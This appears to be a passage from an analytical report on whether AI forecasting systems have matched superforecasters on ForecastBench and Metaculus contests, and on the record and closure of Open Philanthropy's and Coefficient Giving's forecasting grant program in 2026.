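The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would close the gap in (0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years. That would be January 2027 if counted from the October report, or May 2026 if counted from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. FRI's own trend line gave November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

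Forecasters expected AI to take longer. In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028 and the median expert expected it by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* followed in July 2026, four months before the projected date. FRI tested whether the remaining gaps could be due to chance. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed (the p-value) was:

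| Developer | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI (two entries) | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they conclude that a difference is real. A high value does not prove that two forecasters are equal, because it can also result from too little data. FRI therefore wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

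The July systems improved on the October models partly because the tools around them were better. FRI had given the October models simple prompts and no access to news. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entry to rank above superforecasters on market questions. FRI considers market questions a better test in some ways because many are about unusual events that call for judgment.

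### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human score dates from July 2024. The superforecasters in that round had little chance to update their answers and worked largely alone, although earlier research had found that teams forecast better.

FRI compares the AI systems' single forecast per question with the median superforecaster's answer, which already has some of the benefit of a group. The age of the baseline is a more serious problem, because the 2024 results don't show how well superforecasters would do with the AI tools of 2026. FRI acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. As of early December, no results appear to be public. Good Judgment expected that another one-off round would also become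 outdated, and proposed a continuing contest with questions from decision-makers.

Good Judgment's other main objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. FRI shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. Bastani and colleagues had reported that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices and exactly matched them on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that FRI's July announcement did not address this.

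*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis published in August, measured how much copying could achieve. On market questions, FRI subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their resolved questions against the market's 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Cassi's system did slightly better on its own questions, at −0.0220.

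FRI converts these differences to an index on which higher scores are better and 100 is perfect. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, higher than about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

FRI's own test models, which had no outside tools, scored much higher when they were given the market price. Their median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 points for always answering 50%. Many respectable scores on market questions therefore show little independent forecasting ability.

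Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus used the market price from the day the forecasts were due, which was more recent and more accurate than the price FRI had shown forecasters, so even an entry that copied FRI's price exactly would have done slightly worse than the market.

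The copying objection applies less to Cassi's system, which scored well above the level that copying alone would reach. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market by more than chance would easily explain. Dominus argued that it was fair to look at these two separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The superforecasters had seen the market prices too, and some cited them in their explanations. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 resolved market questions, so small differences between them and Cassi's system mean little.

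FRI told Dominus that the current market price is a suitable reference for systems that can search for information. It had already published the scoring method, the advantage models gain from seeing prices, and a separate ranking of models that don't see them. Dominus mainly objected to how other people use the scores.

Some evidence suggests that today's superforecasters can still improve on market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores across 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The superforecasters were also ahead if the Republican won. But the comparison did not include AI systems, and Senate races often swing together, so 16 races provide less evidence than 16 unrelated events would.

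### Metaculus's contests

Each season, Metaculus compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The Pros answer some of the same new questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. It then forms a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer and combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

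It compares the teams with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, this is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros, respectively, gave to what happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 70% and the Pros 80%, the score is 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13.4. Zero is a tie, and a positive average would mean that the bots did better.

| Contest | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
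|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

An average of −20.03 means that the bots gave roughly 18% less probability to the actual outcomes than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for that gap, so it could easily be chance. The improvement since spring was also too small to be significant.

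The change from 2025 was large and can't be due to an old human baseline. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring score was −4.87 to 2.37, well above the interval for the second quarter of 2025, which was −28.63 to −11.41. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

Individual bots still score below the best Pros. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Combining the best bots helps, but adding weaker ones does not. A team of all 274 summer bots would have scored −12.08.

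Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $532,400 from its AI risk budget for tournaments of this kind. It is less clear who paid for the 2026 seasons. The prizes for bot makers total $175,000 a year, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026). The forecasting program's own grant for Metaculus's platform may also have supported the contests indirectly.

### Conditional and long-range forecasts

AI systems have mostly shown skill on questions about whether something will happen, but the program was especially interested in conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a blog post based partly on conversations with FRI staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters in November 2026. FRI was working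 on a new test that would give a better measure within a few months.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. If governments tend to restrict AI after serious accidents, forecasters might correctly expect more accidents in countries with restrictions, even though the restrictions did not cause them. FRI is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see the effect. They can then check the AI's forecast against that effect, but it is uncertain how well success in a game would carry over to real policy.

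AI systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress. Such forecasts matter for AI governance, the intended use of Mantic's grant. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September.

Tests of long-range accuracy will take much longer. Metaculus's contest questions resolve within months. ForecastBench includes forecasts of dataset figures, such as inflation and stock prices, up to ten years ahead, but the three-year forecasts from its first round resolve only in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in 2034. These figures also have long records to extrapolate from, unlike the catastrophes that the program most wanted to forecast.

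## Did the funding improve decisions, and why did the fund close?

A forecast improves a decision only if someone uses it and chooses better as a result. Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking is one place to look for evidence of this, because the organization began recording its grantmakers' predictions in early 2016, long before it had a forecasting program.

### The funder's own predictions

When grantmakers recommended a grant, they could add predictions about it, such as an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew it. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) counted 2,850 such predictions by March 2022, more than a year before Tereick arrived. Of the 1,345 that had come due, grantmakers had marked 743 as true or false.

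The grantmakers' average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 baseline. Untrained first-year participants in Tetlock's tournaments had scored about 0.21, though on different questions. Events generally happened about as often as the grantmakers predicted. The exception was predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of these.

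The grantmakers were weaker at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Forecasters call this ability resolution, and Prieto put it at 0.037 on a scale where 0.25 would be perfect. A forecaster would get the same score by sorting events into two equal groups, one in which 31% happened and one in which 69% did. Better calibration would have improved the grantmakers' overall score only from 0.217 to about 0.213. To do much better, they would have had to learn more about each question, which would have taken longer than the seconds or minutes they spent on most predictions. Prieto was unsure that the extra time would be worth it.

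The grantmakers usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the results look better than they were. The data also can't show whether forecasting led to better grants. Open Philanthropy logged predictions only after approving a grant, so there are none for the grants it turned down. Prieto also did not compare grants made with and without predictions.

Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make predictions, but there seems to be no public report on their accuracy newer than the 2022 one, to which Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* refers readers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) analyzes forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus, not those of its own staff.

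### Why do so few customers pay for forecasts?

The program's value was in dispute from the day Tereick announced it. In the comments on Tereick's 2024 post, one critic asked whether FRI had any paying clients and how much Metaculus earned from customers. The critic argued that thousands of organizations depend on knowing what will happen, so they would pay well for useful forecasts. The critic also thought many forecasts left out what mattered. For example, a forecast that Vladimir Putin has a 26% chance of losing power within two years doesn't cover what that would mean for Ukraine.

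Another commenter answered that executives have little reason to buy forecasts, because they receive only a small share of the profit from a better prediction but take all the embarrassment if the prediction shows they were wrong. The critic replied that business owners, who would keep the profit, weren't buying either. A Metaculus employee questioned the test, asking why reducing the risk of a catastrophe required commercial clients.

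Tereick conceded that judgmental forecasting had been less successful than one might have expected ten years earlier. He said his team was probably far more likely than other grantmakers to ask applicants why their work wasn't a business. But he did not think the small market proved that forecasts lacked value. He suggested that free-riding might explain it, since working out how to make judgmental forecasting useful is expensive and other companies could copy the results without paying. This is a reasonable case for funding research on methods, but it explains less convincingly why companies don't buy forecasts on questions that matter mainly to themselves.

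Tereick's main example of success was FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He said it had changed the beliefs of some people in the effective altruism movement, which in turn had affected careers and how money was allocated, but he gave no specific cases. The critic had pointed out that superforecasters were much less worried about extinction than most people in the movement, and doubted that this had changed how the movement spent its money. FRI found that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so any influence was probably on people who read the results.

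He also noted that forecasting had received only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending and did not need to become a huge industry to justify that amount. The small share limits how much money could have been wasted, but it doesn't show that these grants did more good than other grants would have.

### Comparison with AI safety grants

Eli Lifland made that comparison in the same discussion, and thought most of Open Philanthropy's past forecasting grants had much lower expected value than its AI safety grants. Lifland was researching AI forecasts and was affiliated with the forecasting group Samotsvety and with Sage, one of the program's grantees. Lifland thought Metaculus and INFER had achieved little that the public could see for their cost, but might have had some private influence.

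Part of the argument was that people overrate superforecasters. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on short-term questions, often about geopolitics, and Lifland expected specialists to do better in many other fields. For example, grantmakers would probably predict the results of grants much better than superforecasters would. Open Philanthropy's data can't test this, because no superforecasters answered the same questions.

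Lifland was more enthusiastic about AI forecasting tools, and about forecasts of specific AI dangers by people with subject knowledge and strong track records, which might help AI companies assess risks. The program later funded AI forecasting at Mantic and FutureSearch, and its last call for proposals was entirely about AI tools.

Ozzie Gooen, who also worked in the field, thought it unfair to compare forecasting with AI safety because AI safety had had more time to develop good ideas and attract talented people. Gooen likened forecasting to accounting, which rarely produces a single big decision but helps an organization make better decisions. Lifland replied that AI safety had also received little attention until the mid-to-late 2010s, while Tetlock had studied forecasting for a long time. Neither quantified the benefits. Lifland later said the original comment had probably been too harsh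 on projects unrelated to AI, and did not confidently claim that the program shouldn't exist.

### What did the money achieve?

Shortly after the fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch renewed the criticism in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026). He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, and had made a five-figure sum betting on Polymarket, so he stood to gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

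Abramovitch argued in the post that funders connected to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. Other causes had results to show, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by malaria charities. Abramovitch wrote that taking a chance on forecasting may have been sensible, but that funders who make risky bets have to stop when the bets don't work.

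The $100 million was a rough total for many funders, and it included investments in companies. The forecasting program's total was a little over $50 million, about half of it from before Tereick's time. That is still enough to make it fair to ask for results. At least one item in the post was wrong. It said that the Swift Centre had received millions for research and teaching, but Abramovitch accepted a correction from a representative, who said that it had not and that most of its income came from organizations that hired it.

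Abramovitch also argued that private investors would pay for forecasting platforms anyway, as they had already put billions of dollars into Polymarket and its rival Kalshi. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and co-founder, replied in the comments that prediction markets are poorly suited to much of what decision-makers need. They give traders little reason to work on distant or very unlikely events and have no good way to estimate a policy's effects. FRI pays experts and forecasters directly to answer such questions. This is a good answer for FRI's work on catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for public platforms whose questions resolve within months.

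One skeptic in the thread thought that asking three smart people would be more useful than consulting a crowd. An economist who studies forecasts of social science experiments replied that averaging even five forecasts gives much of the benefit of a crowd, and that researchers know this only because they have studied forecasting. If so, the research was useful, but it also suggests that many decision-makers could use a small panel instead of a large platform.

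### Which examples can be checked?

Rosenberg listed several decisions and reports that FRI had influenced, but said the institute couldn't share many details because of confidentiality. He has an obvious interest in showing that FRI was influential, though he also said forecasting research had had far less impact than he had hoped. The table separates public information from claims supported only by the statements of the organizations involved.

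| Claimed influence | Public evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for AI benchmarks | The call cites the tournament | Whether Open Philanthropy would have made the call anyway |
| Policy reports, including the International AI Safety Report | Citations of FRI's work | Whether the citations affected any policy |
| AI companies' policies on developing more capable models | FRI's statement | Which companies, and what they changed |
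| Advice to senior US national security officials | FRI's statement | What the officials did with it |
| Swift Centre advice to AI companies and a UK minister's team | The Swift Centre's statement | Whether the advice improved any decision |

The benchmark call is the best-documented case. According to Rosenberg, the tournament's forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and showed that progress on those tests would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg said these findings helped inspire the call, which sought harder tests based on consequential real-world tasks.

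The call, now on Coefficient Giving's website, supports part of this account. It says that debate about the existing evidence rarely leads to much agreement, citing the tournament in a footnote as an example. The call thus used the tournament's failure to change participants' minds as an argument for better tests. A later call published by Coefficient Giving reports that testers in the UK and US used some of the resulting benchmarks to examine AI models before release.

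This is evidence of influence, but it is weak evidence about Tereick's own grantmaking because the tournament took place before he arrived and the money for the benchmarks came from the AI risk budget. Open Philanthropy also supported FRI's forecasting benchmark through the call.

In the March 2026 letter, Berger, the funder's chief executive, wrote that AI models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts had predicted, and linked to more recent FRI research checking the tournament's accuracy. He also said that the organization's leaders had been paying more attention to the possibility that advanced AI would arrive soon. He gave several reasons for this, and cited FRI's research to show that forecasters had been wrong. A record of past errors can therefore be useful to decision-makers, though the program's main aim was to give them accurate forecasts.

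Outside Open Philanthropy, GiveWell is also publicly known to have used forecasts during the 2025 aid cuts, but it did not say how much they changed its grants.

Influencing a decision does not always improve it. When the Swift Centre mentioned its work for AI companies, one commenter worried that helping them at all might speed up dangerous AI development. The Swift Centre's representative defended work such as testing models for dangerous behavior. Judging a case like this would require knowing both what the company did with the advice and what it would have done without it.

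Rosenberg thought it fairer to compare FRI with think tanks and organizations that publish data, whose benefits are widespread and hard to measure. The comparison is sensible, but he also said that most attempts to evaluate such organizations had disappointed him and that FRI should do better. The economist in the discussion was planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect real decisions. Such a trial could measure the effect, which examples can only suggest, by comparing people who receive forecasts with similar people who don't.

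### Did the program fund the right kind of forecasting?

Some defenders of forecasting agreed that funders had spent much of the money badly. The Swift Centre's representative thought the vast majority had gone to the wrong things, platforms and research, and that a few hundred thousand dollars would be enough to maintain core platforms such as Metaculus. In the representative's view, the real benefit comes from working directly with decision-makers, which funders had never paid for.

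The Swift Centre sells exactly this service. "Never" is also an exaggeration, because the program had paid for the Swift Centre's own workshops with UK policymakers and for a platform to inform RAND's work. The complaint is otherwise largely accurate about where the money went. It is harder to know whether direct work would have done more good, because the Swift Centre, like FRI, said it couldn't give specifics about its work for AI companies.

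A staff member at Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors and has made its own forecasting grants, offered a more detailed way to think about this. The staff member, a superforecaster speaking personally, divided forecasting investments into four kinds:

- calibration, meaning research on more accurate techniques
- diffusion, such as new platforms that make forecasting more popular
- capacity, meaning regular forecasting within influential institutions
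- public goods, meaning organizations whose forecasts many others can use.

The staff member saw little value in more precise calibration, because no important institution would know how to act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. Building forecasting capacity seemed more promising to the staff member. Founders Pledge had helped start a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security, and almost everyone interviewed about that grant thought the main benefit was that staff had to ask precise questions and find out where they disagreed. They considered good forecasts a side effect.

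If that is right, Brier scores don't measure much of what makes forecasting useful, and AI systems that only supply a number may not provide it. The RAND grant fits the capacity category best, while Metaculus combines diffusion with a public good. FRI's work covers both calibration and public goods. The disagreements in its AI risk estimates are far larger than two percentage points, so the objection to precise calibration doesn't apply to most of that work.

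The Founders Pledge commenter also thought it was too early to say whether the spending had worked. In 2024, Tereick wrote about whether forecasting would look like a successful focus area in five to ten years, but the fund closed after about two years.

### How the fund closed

Coefficient Giving wound down the fund in the middle of the program's largest call for proposals. It stopped accepting applications on 7 February 2026, having told applicants to expect a response within six to eight weeks. On 25 February it announced the closure, saying it would still evaluate the proposals but expected to make fewer awards. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

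A commenter on Abramovitch's post put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million, which would probably make 2025 its largest year, so the closure did not follow a long decline in spending. About $10 million of the 2025 total was the three-year award to FRI.

Coefficient Giving has not published a reason for closing the fund. The February notice and the fund's page don't give one, Berger's letter of 12 March doesn't mention the closure, and Coefficient Giving's updates on the Effective Altruism Forum later in 2026 don't explain it. Critics of forecasting welcomed the decision, but there is no public evidence that their arguments caused it, and Abramovitch's post was published too late to have caused it.

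The most direct outside account is *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) by Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting. Only paying subscribers can read the part about the program. The free part says that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed, which left Sempere freer to speak but also gave him a personal stake in the subject.

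Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a list of the proposals it funded, so it is unknown how much the total differed from the planned $8–10 million. It says on the fund's page that it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, but doesn't list the grants. In March, a separate funding call for courses, conferences and similar programs still included forecasting and AI tools for better reasoning, according to *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a University of Washington research center.

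The change is probably easiest for grantees whose work concerns AI. Open Philanthropy had already paid for FRI's expert panel from the AI risk budget, and FRI's general grant from 2025 was meant to last three years. Forecasting projects on other subjects no longer have a dedicated fund. One commenter on Abramovitch's post thought the new arrangement would make the grants more useful, because each would presumably have to meet the standards of the fund that paid for it. Abramovitch was glad the fund had closed, but expected Coefficient Giving to give at least $5 million for forecasting in 2026 or 2027.
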